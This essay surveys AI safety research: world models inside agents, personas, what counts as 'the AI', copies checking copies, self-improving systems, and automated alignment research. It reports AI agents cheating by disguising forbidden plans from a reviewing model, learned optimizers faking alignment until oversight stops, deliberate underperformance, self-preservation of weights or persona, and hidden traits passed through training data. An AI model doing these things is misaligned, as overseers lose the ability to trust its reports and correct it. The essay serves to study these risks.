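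Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. Even so, the method recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

The theorem completes a set of three inferences among an agent's behaviour, its goal and its model of the world. Planning works out behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and a model, and Richens and colleagues work out the model from behaviour and a goal. Anyone who studies a capable agent is therefore also studying a world model, so it makes little sense to treat the two as competing objects of study.

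The theorem doesn't establish the converse, that a good predictor must have goals, and a flood simulator is a counterexample. Nor does the theorem show that an agent plans with its model, only that its choices contain the model's information. The choices of an agent that cares only about its next step may reveal nothing, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needs no model of how its world changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything.

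Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to check those agents' plans. But the error bound can be too loose to catch rare disasters. For an action with a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the bound is 1.1 percentage points with 201-step goals and δ at 0.2, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating the disaster as impossible. The method also depends on the agent doing its best at each goal, and an agent that failed on purpose could make the extracted model inaccurate.

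### Adding a planner

To turn a world model into an agent, a programmer only has to add a utility function and a loop that applies the expected-utility rule and carries out the result. Bengio and colleagues describe a simpler route, in which a user keeps asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and has other software do it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits its guarantee to dangers that arise inside the predictor, and doesn't rule out someone using the predictor in an agent.

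The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users will have good reasons to turn a predictive model into an agent. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read each answer and decide what to do. It can also become better at prediction, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing.

Developers already build world models to improve AI agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate the software environments in which agents work. It explores keeping this simulator separate from the agent and training one model to do both jobs. In the second case, the predictor and the agent are the same model, so a theorist cannot rely on a boundary between them.

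A planner also makes the model's errors matter more. Suppose a thousand plans each have a 50 per cent chance of working, and the model's estimates are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 66 per cent likely to work. If a computer searches a billion such plans, the top one will look about 80 per cent likely to work, but its real chance will still be 50 per cent. The search favours plans that the model overrates, even though the model hasn't changed or acquired a goal. A person who reads the forecasts and picks the most attractive one does the same thing on a smaller scale.

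If theorists draw the boundary around the world model alone, it does badly on the test of cause, because the harm comes from what someone does with its answers. Intervention is easier, since developers can restrict the questions people may ask, limit estimated harm, or refuse to connect the model to anything that acts. But these are rules about users, and competitors may not adopt them.

### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

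Training might produce a system with goals of its own even if nobody adds a planner. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that maximizes its long-run accuracy, which it could improve by making the world more predictable. To prevent this, they propose training on a fixed set of data, so that the system can improve its score only by changing its own parameters.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the weighting formula works against hidden goals. A theory that includes instructions for pursuing a goal is longer than one that doesn't, and 10 extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. Scheming would also use some of its limited computation, which would make its predictions worse. This argument may not hold, because a system that predicts people well already contains detailed models of how agents pursue goals, and using one of them might take few extra bits. Bengio and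 colleagues say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

Hubinger and colleagues expect prediction to be the easiest training objective to instil faithfully because it is simple, and they think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. Their whole scheme depends on this, and they acknowledge that a language model might be something other than a predictor, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb.

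Jeremy Gillen used to think that lightly tuned predictors stay safe. He gave up that view because he thinks a superhuman helper has to get past unfamiliar obstacles. That argument applies however developers train the helper, so he now thinks the amount of reinforcement learning matters much less than he had supposed. He grants that a faithful simulation of a good person would be safe, since it would have that person's goals, but he expects that nobody will build one because it would be less competent than the alternatives.

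People who still favour the older view have two main replies. The first is that a system can be able to work towards goals without having a fixed one. It might pursue whatever goal its instructions supply and drop it afterwards. Gillen agrees that capability implies only the ability to work towards goals, but thinks that a system without a fixed goal is unstable. A person who abandons every task at the sight of ice cream will notice the problem and try to fix it, and Gillen expects a capable AI system to fix its own inconsistencies in the same way. That is plausible for a system that keeps learning as it works, but less so for Scientist AI, which would start afresh with every question.

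The second reply is that nobody needs superhuman helpers. Thousands of copies working at a human level could do a great deal of safety research, perhaps enough to show people how to build the next system safely. Gillen doubts that the research would be good enough, and expects that developers would make the system smarter if they found progress too slow. Hubinger and colleagues are closer to his view than they may seem, because they recommend conditioning only for human-level and slightly superhuman work and expect people to need other methods after that.

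The disagreement is partly about what counts as useful. A system can estimate that a patch has a 3 per cent chance of harming someone without overcoming any obstacle in the world, so Gillen's argument is weaker against a guardrail than against an automated researcher. But estimating the harm from an unfamiliar plan might require research. The predictor would then have to decide what to investigate, and Gillen's argument would apply again.

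### When the world changes faster than the model

The formula P(o | e, a) can stay the same throughout a takeoff, so the object does well on the test of identity. But rapid progress in AI changes the probabilities themselves, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes are fixed. If 5 per cent of the relationships a model relies on stop holding each month, 54 per cent of them still hold after a year, and if 20 per cent stop holding each month, 7 per cent do.

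Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at pursuing new goals in one environment without having learnt what it needs to cope when that environment changes. Suppose the boiler shop's sales and its rivals' prices rise and fall together. To plan in the town as it is, the stock agent may need to know only that they move together. If the rivals hand their pricing over to AI, the agent needs to know which was causing the other.

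*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should revise their models as they go, with formal checks built into the learning. It argues that this is feasible by citing separate advances, such as learned models with measurable errors, but combining them is still a proposal. Also, a guarantee proved about one version of a model may not hold after the model is revised.

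During a takeoff, other AI systems may be the hardest things to predict. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent could find harmful plans that look harmless to the guardrail. A predictor used as a guardrail may meet this requirement in January but fail it by June if developers improve their agents faster than the predictor. They would then have to hold the agents back until the predictor caught up, or keep using a guardrail that the agents could outwit.

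## Which part of a language model counts as the AI

Suppose both of the boiler shop's agents run on the same commercial language model and differ only in their prompts. We could count two AI systems, because the prompts produce different behaviour, or one, because the same network produces both. A million other shops may also use that network. Anyone who claims that "the AI" is safe has to say whether they mean an agent with a particular prompt or the network that all the agents share.

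*The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay on how AI systems represent themselves, lists several candidates for what counts as the AI. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets inside the network. An instance is one conversation running on those weights. A persona is the character that users meet. A scaffolded system is the model together with its tools, prompts and memory. A model family is a series of versions under one name, such as Claude. The list also includes all the running instances taken together.

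| Candidate | When a conversation ends | When the prompt changes | When a new version ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | Stay the same | Give way to a new set |
| Instance | Stops, unless someone reopens the transcript | Continues, perhaps with a different character | Stops, or continues on another network |
| Persona | Reappears in the next conversation | May shift or disappear | Survives if training recreates it |
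| Scaffolded system | Keeps its saved notes | Keeps its notes but may use them differently | Keeps its notes, which a new network reads |
| Model family | Continues | Continues | Gains a member |

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because a provider can compute each reply on a different machine. But a conversation may last only an afternoon, so Chalmers's answer is less useful to a developer who needs a safety claim that also holds for next month's conversations.

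### A network that produces characters

Before language models, people who wrote about AI mostly expected it to be an agent with its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In *Simulators* (2022), an essay on Conjecture's website, the pseudonymous writer Janus argues that a language model such as GPT is none of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains that such a model can play the part of any of them.

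Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both falling rocks and people with goals but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a network that predicts text can produce a character with goals, a character without any, or a weather report. Janus calls the network a simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a network's guess about the writer's beliefs and goals can shape what it writes next. Suppose a customer asks whether she needs a new boiler, and the network gives a 70 per cent chance that the reply comes from an honest plumber and a 30 per cent chance that it comes from a pushy salesman. The plumber would open with "probably not" 80 per cent of the time and the salesman 10 per cent. If the reply opens that way, the chance that the speaker is the plumber rises to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.03), or 95 per cent.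 The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan accordingly describes language models as role-playing a distribution of characters at once.

On this view, we can ask which characters the network produces, how often, and what makes it switch between them, but it makes little sense to ask whether the network itself is honest.

### Anthropic's persona selection model

After pretraining, developers post-train the simulator before they sell it, rewarding some answers and discouraging others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an article from Anthropic, argues that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the network can already simulate. The article calls this character the Assistant.

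Under their model, we can predict what a network will learn from a training example by considering what sort of character would give that answer. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to say that it wanted to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would also have written it.

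Evidence for the theory also comes from inside the networks. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthens or weakens this kind of misbehaviour, and the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. But Marks and colleagues point out that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns a network learns later. Researchers may therefore be finding more evidence for the theory than they should.

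### Where goals could reside

Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does, and they consider several rival accounts. If it does, developers could concentrate on giving the Assistant a good character.

On the operating-system account, the network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On the shoggoth account, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from horror fiction that AI researchers like to draw wearing a friendly mask.

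On the router account, a model rewarded for keeping people chatting might learn a simple mechanism that switches it to a different character whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue longer conversations, even if none of its characters cared about them.

An actor would be another human-like character who plays the Assistant and may distort the part. For example, someone playing Hamlet could have the prince demand higher pay for actors. On the narrative account, the danger is in the story the network generates. In a novel about a helpful assistant, the assistant may slowly become corrupt without ever planning to.

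The most useful example I know for deciding what counts as the AI comes from Marks and colleagues. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about them. Each character would pass a test of honesty, but the user would still get a false impression.

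One experiment is evidence against the idea that a post-trained network is a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the network completed it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the message, some with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured whichever result led to the task Claude prefers. The pretrained network typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

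A faithful simulator would have predicted a fair coin, so this is a reason for caution about using a post-trained model as a neutral predictor. But it doesn't show whose preference it is. The network could have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits could be carrying over into everything the network writes.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained network might. This also makes a strong shoggoth less likely, because we might expect some sign of alien goals when the Assistant is absent. But a sufficiently careful shoggoth would give no sign, and Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which account is right.

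### The Pando argument

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't kill the rest, which makes each trunk look like an individual, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that individuality in AI systems is often more like Pando's than like a person's.

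A person's body, mind and ambitions go together, but a language model's network and the characters it produces can be separated. The same network can support a polite character called Claude and a sneaky one that Kulveit calls Fraud. One character can probably also run on several networks, if someone fine-tunes them on enough of its conversations. So when researchers report that a model is scheming or protecting its goals, Kulveit asks what is doing the scheming.

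He thinks that researchers who picture a model as a human-like individual may overestimate how stable and goal-directed it is, since its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also underestimate how well separate instances can cooperate. He illustrates this with someone who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fight. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is hard because the person knows too much about what each hand will do. Safety schemes that set copies of a model against each other may have the same problem.

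The argument shows that a claim about scheming is incomplete until someone says which unit it is about. It doesn't rule out scheming or the study of it. The unit matters in practice because, as *The Artificial Self* points out, self-preservation looks different for each one. A system that identifies with its weights might try to stop developers from deleting them, while one that identifies with its persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. A security team that watches only for stolen weights would miss the second attempt.

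The unit also affects how well a system can resist manipulation. Suppose an instance has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to a manipulative request, and the user can erase the conversation and try again. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the user learns from each refusal while the instance starts each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones.

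### Which boundary models prefer

*Models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments from the same project as *The Artificial Self*. The researchers gave each model a description of itself in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They then asked it to rate, on a scale from −2 to +2, switching to each of seven descriptions. They tested 15 models from six companies, including several versions of Claude and GPT, and ran ten trials for each combination of model and starting description.

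| Description on offer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| You are the weights | +0.59 |
| You are the character | +0.58 |
| You are the weights, reworded | +0.58 |
| You have a professional role | −0.02 |
| You belong to a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| You are the weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The reworded description scored almost the same as the original, so the models were probably responding to its meaning. The low score for contradictions may reflect something weaker than a need for a coherent self. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that models given an incoherent description can prefer to keep it, although this tendency is weaker in newer models.

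A second experiment compared six boundaries: the instance, the weights, the character, the scaffolded system, the family, and all instances together. When 13 models started with only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 rated the character highest. But when models were given one of the six descriptions, they chose to keep it 75 to 96 per cent of the time. Models told they were a single instance, the least attractive option from the neutral start, rated that description 4.95 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.96 that models told they were the character gave theirs.

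A model's answer about what it is therefore depends a good deal on what someone has just told it. It also depends on training, and some companies train their models to describe themselves in particular ways. GPT-5.2, for example, never chose to remain a collective, and the researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against personas that spread from one conversation to another.

These ratings measure models' statements, but *The Artificial Self* also reports that telling a model to adopt a different boundary can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. If that holds up, an evaluation that specifies the goal but not the boundary omits a factor that is about as important as the goal. A model's description of itself can also change during a conversation about something else if the other party makes assumptions about what the model is.

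### A thousand copies

Suppose a thousand shops each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing this winter. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent. The chance that they all fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by 1,999 zeros and a one.

Now suppose the copies fail only because of one hidden flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance of being there. In 99 winters out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other every shop fails. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but a town can cope with ten broken shops much more easily than with a thousand.

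If a flaw shared by all the copies accounts for only a tenth of each copy's risk of failure, the chance that they all fail together is still about 1 in 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to using one copy to check another. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If they share the flaw, the chance is 1 in 100, and the second copy adds nothing. Testing more copies doesn't help either, because a test that misses the flaw in one will miss it in all of them.

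A vote among copies can reduce the errors they don't share, which Hägele and colleagues call variance, but not the bias they all share.

### What it means for two AIs to be the same

A checker may fail in the same ways as the agent it checks, depending on what else the two share. Suppose the owner of the boiler shop wants a second AI to review the pricing agent's decisions.

If two AI systems run on the same weights, they have the same hidden flaws and may more easily pass each other signals that people can't read. Using a differently fine-tuned version of the same pretrained network for one of them helps only partly, since flaws from pretraining may remain. Using a model from another company helps more, but Kulveit notes that most leading models have similar training and are even vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks.

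Two AIs can also share context, meaning the text they have read. If the owner asks for the review in the same conversation, the network can reuse its internal calculations from when it set the price, including any signal to approve that price. A new instruction at the start of the conversation makes the network recalculate everything after it, but the reviewer still reads the same words, so a misleading message from a supplier could fool both AIs. A shared memory bank creates a similar link between separate conversations.

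Finally, they can share a training incentive. If developers reward both the agent and the reviewer whenever a sale goes through, both may learn to favor approval, even if they come from different companies. Conversely, a single network can play three sides in a game with a separate reward for each, so training doesn't directly reward one player for helping another.

So the owner has to decide which shared cause of failure worries her most and separate the two systems in that respect, because she can't make the reviewer "a different AI" in general.

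### What survives a change of model

Weights are a poor basis for calling a system the same AI throughout a takeoff, because developers keep replacing them. The model family continues by definition, but a shared name guarantees very little about what the next version will do. Saved notes also carry over, and the new model may follow a mistaken instruction that the old one left in them.

A persona can persist when developers replace the network behind it. They can deliberately train the new network to play the old character, but some traits may carry over unintentionally because text about earlier AI systems ends up in later training data. After ChatGPT became popular, chatbots from other companies sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives a more benign example. A model produces a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and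 blogs, and the next round of training reinforces whatever calculation produced it, even if no version of the model has this as a goal.

A flaw could spread in the same way, so even after replacing every copy with the new version, the thousand shops could still all fail together from a hidden cause.

The persona may also survive but explain less and less of what the system does. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning can master chess and Go without imitating anyone, so Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character. They didn't notice their persona-based account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure its accuracy.

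Developers could repeat the coin experiment on every new version. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the preferences that appeared outside the Assistant's voice matched the Assistant's own. If a later network favoured outcomes that the Assistant didn't, developers would have reason to doubt that the Assistant's character was still the right thing to study.

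## The process that produces each successor

A theorist who studies one network has to start again whenever developers replace it, but the process that makes the replacements may last longer. If the firm that makes the boiler shop's software uses the same training procedure for every new pricing agent, a result about that procedure would also apply to agents the firm hasn't trained yet.

### What training selects

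Training rewards behaviour, and very different policies can behave the same way during training. Suppose the pricing agent learned from winters in which stock ran low only because customers were buying a lot. "Raise prices when demand is high" and "raise prices when stock is low" would have earned the same reward. The two policies diverge only when a second agent starts cutting stock for reasons unrelated to demand.

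*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more serious version of this problem, in which training produces a system that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one the developers trained for. The standard comparison is natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who want many other things and use contraception. If a learned optimizer understands that it is in training and wants to keep its present objective, it could also score well by doing what the developers reward until they stop checking.

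A learned policy may not maximize a simple objective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it need not maximize its training criterion, so when a system fails, developers have to find out whether the fault lies in the criterion, the learning or the execution.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth asks what kinds of system a selection process must produce across a broad class of environments. One of his examples comes from gambling. Suppose several trading programs bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60 per cent of the time. A program that stakes everything on each toss has the highest expected wealth, but its chance of surviving 20 tosses is about 1 in 27,000. If a program always stakes 20 per cent of its money, that money grows by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run, faster than with any other fixed share.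 After enough tosses, programs like this will almost certainly hold nearly all the money, so an outsider could predict how the survivors bet without reading their code.

The prediction holds only if the odds stay the same over many rounds of selection. During a takeoff, developers may change what they reward every few months, so a theorem about where selection ends up may not describe the systems they have at any given time.

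### Trusting an equally capable successor

An agent that designs its own successor could check the design before building it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the same goals repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

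Suppose both agents reason in a formal theory T, such as ordinary arithmetic. The first agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the first agent never saw. It has to argue in general terms that the successor acts only when T proves an action safe, and that its actions will therefore be safe. The last step requires T to prove, for every action b:

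if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

Löb's theorem rules this out. Writing □P for "T proves P", it says:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

So if T could prove that every action it proves safe is safe, it would prove that all actions are safe, including filling the boiler with petrol. If T is consistent and proves that filling the boiler with petrol is unsafe, it can't prove that general statement, which the agent needs in order to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The agent therefore can't approve such a successor, even if there is nothing wrong with it.

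The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves (□P → P), and add "P is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove P, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T already proves P.

An agent can avoid the problem by building a successor with a weaker theory. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that T's proofs are sound can approve a successor that uses T alone. But each generation gives up one such assumption, so an agent that starts with ten can produce only ten generations of successors, each with a weaker theory than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction with a counter that falls by one each generation. No axiom specifies the counter's value, so every generation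 can use the same theory.

Another approach is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. An agent can be 99 per cent confident in its successor's reasoning without claiming that the reasoning is always sound. *Understanding Trust* sketches results in which expected-utility agents keep their properties from one generation to the next by using decision theories that choose a policy for all situations in advance.

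The obstacle may not matter much in practice, since nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs. In the thread that announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one participant conceded that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the obstacle brings anyone closer to a safe AI, but defended it as a rare problem on which researchers can tell whether their argument works. The obstacle is also an exact version of what Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation.

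### Whether goals survive the change

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that an agent will preserve its goal if it scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts what it would do after a change. Suppose the boiler shop's stock agent expects £460 from its winter order and is offered a new goal that any outcome satisfies perfectly. With that goal, it would order nothing and earn nothing. If it meets both conditions, it compares £0 with £460 and refuses. An agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will have at the time accepts the offer, because it expects a perfect score.

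Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the second kind of agent never changes itself in a way that makes its later actions worse by its present goal. A third kind, which ignores how a change would affect its later choices, may lose its goal by accident. The result assumes that the agent plans perfectly and already has a precise goal, which are strong assumptions for a language model. The agent will also preserve a wrong goal as carefully as a right one.

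Nate Soares argued in 2022 that alignment may fail at what he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but the properties that made it safe do not. Feedback from the world corrects an agent's false beliefs and failed plans whatever its goals are, so many kinds of training should lead to similar skills, but no comparable feedback corrects a wrong goal.

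Soares supports this with an analogy to human evolution, which Quintin Pope disputes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Before that, nearly everything an individual learned died with them, because evolution could pass on only genes. AI training acts directly on what the network has learned and keeps it from one step to the next, so there is no similar jump to gain by starting to retain it. Pope's objection to the analogy is good, but it doesn't address Soares's point about feedback.

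Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have considered the more hopeful possibility that a system which already had the right goals before the turn would try to keep them. The Everitt result would then benefit people, but developers would first need to find such a system.

### A loop that includes people and computers

Recursive improvement can occur across a whole research system, not only in one program that rewrites itself. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an arrangement of AI agents, staff, automated evaluators and computers in which the gains from one cycle help produce the next. They distinguish this from the weaker claim that AI helps with research, since AI could help a great deal without those gains contributing to the next cycle.

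Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, write the process as two equations:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where A learns according to Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here h is the policy that does the task, including any prompts, memory and tools around the model. E is new experience and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. B, the inductive bias, covers the choices that govern learning, such as which data to train on. U is the procedure that revises B, and in full recursive self-improvement it also revises itself. Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches:

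| What changes | The fix | What later cycles inherit |
|---|---|---|
| h | An instruction to run tests before submitting | Better-tested patches |
| B | A new rule for choosing training examples | Policies that learn from different examples |
| U | A new procedure for finding such rules | Different ways of changing how policies learn |

If only the system h changes, a theorem about the training procedure U can cover every generation. If U changes too, the procedure the theorem describes may no longer exist, and it becomes unclear whether later versions of the process count as the same process, just as it is unclear for the systems it produces. Expanding the process under study to include whatever changes U would help only if that added part stayed fixed.

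A mistake in such a loop can persist after its cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a task agent and its own editing procedure. Some poisoned benchmark tasks used security certificates that no independent party had signed. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

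### Errors that fade or grow

An invented model shows what to look for across many generations:

error in the next generation = a × current error + d

Each generation multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds new error d. If d is 0.01 and a is 0.8, the error settles at 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. If a is 1.1 instead, an error that starts at zero reaches about 0.57 after 20 generations and keeps growing.

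After three generations, though, the two errors are 0.024 and 0.033, and a noisy test could easily miss the difference. Careful work on each new model mainly reduces d. If a stays at 1.1, dividing d by ten only delays the error of 0.57 until about generation 43.

An independent check that catches old mistakes would lower *a*. The value of *a* might exceed 1 if a flawed model chose its successor's training data, or if a more capable successor acted on the same flaw more effectively. Nobody has measured *a* for a real line of AI systems, and it may not be constant. Using a single number for error also puts a rude answer and a hidden plan on the same scale, although they are different kinds of error.

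### Experiments with repeated updates

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, split equally between coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. Its quality scores rose by 18.3 per cent in coding, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. The researchers recorded no violations of their constraints in coding or mathematics but 170 in truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications.

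The paper also computes a Goal Drift Index from changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of the model's outputs. Its average stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in each area, below the alarm level of 0.44. But because the index measures only outputs, it could stay low if the model lost its goal and kept its style, or rise if the model's answers improved a great deal while its goal stayed the same. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another, so its findings on stability need confirmation.

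*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrained four models in successive rounds. In each round, the system attacks the current model, searches for a way to train it against the attacks that worked, and accepts the safest candidate that passes a gate. To pass, a candidate must be safer than its predecessor and must follow instructions and answer harmless requests almost as well as the original model did.

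Comparing each successor's abilities with the original model's prevents small losses from adding up. If each model could score 2 points lower than its predecessor, the score could fall by 20 points over ten rounds. A limit of 2 points below the original keeps the total loss to 2 points, however many rounds there are.

The training cut the average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack over several turns of conversation that wasn't used in training, from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent. But the gate protects only what it measures, and one model, Ministral, lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science that wasn't part of the gate, although this was a single run. Each model went through only one to three accepted rounds, too few to show whether errors would fade or grow over twenty. The search procedure stayed fixed, so the study doesn't test what happens when U changes.

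Another experiment found that traits can pass between models without anyone seeing them in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the result. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers this way.

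The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different pretrained networks. Cloud, Le and colleagues prove that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a single small enough training step that imitates the teacher can't move the student away from it, whatever the text is about. So if one model writes training data for another from the same pretrained network, people who read all of it may still miss what it passes on.

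### AI systems that research alignment

The same loop could help if AI systems found and repaired flaws faster than they passed them on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, read its score and tried again.

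The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents did equally well whether or not they were given a human idea to start from.

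Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spend about 60 hours designing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best set contained only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on this set scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

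The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, they reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. Chen and colleagues worry that an agent more intent on reward would cheat more skilfully. They also warn that the approach can't address failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. And if the serious failures appear only after days of work, each test will take days, so alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities.

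In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research that no benchmark can score. In the plan they examine, each agent helps people estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the next agent, which helps assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

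Different pieces of evidence that a model is not scheming may share a flaw. Suppose developers begin with even odds, and five experiments each favour "not scheming" by three to one. If the experiments are independent, the combined odds are 243 to 1 against scheming, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.4 per cent. If all five depend on the same assumption about how the model behaves in tests, they may be worth little more than one experiment, which leaves the chance close to 25 per cent. Treating them as independent would then make the assessment far too confident, even if each experiment were correct as far as it goes.

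People make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to spot in research done by AI. Agents trained for human approval will tend to make the errors that human reviewers miss. They may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Shared weights and training make their errors more alike, and the connections can be hard to see in a huge volume of research. Eventually the arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

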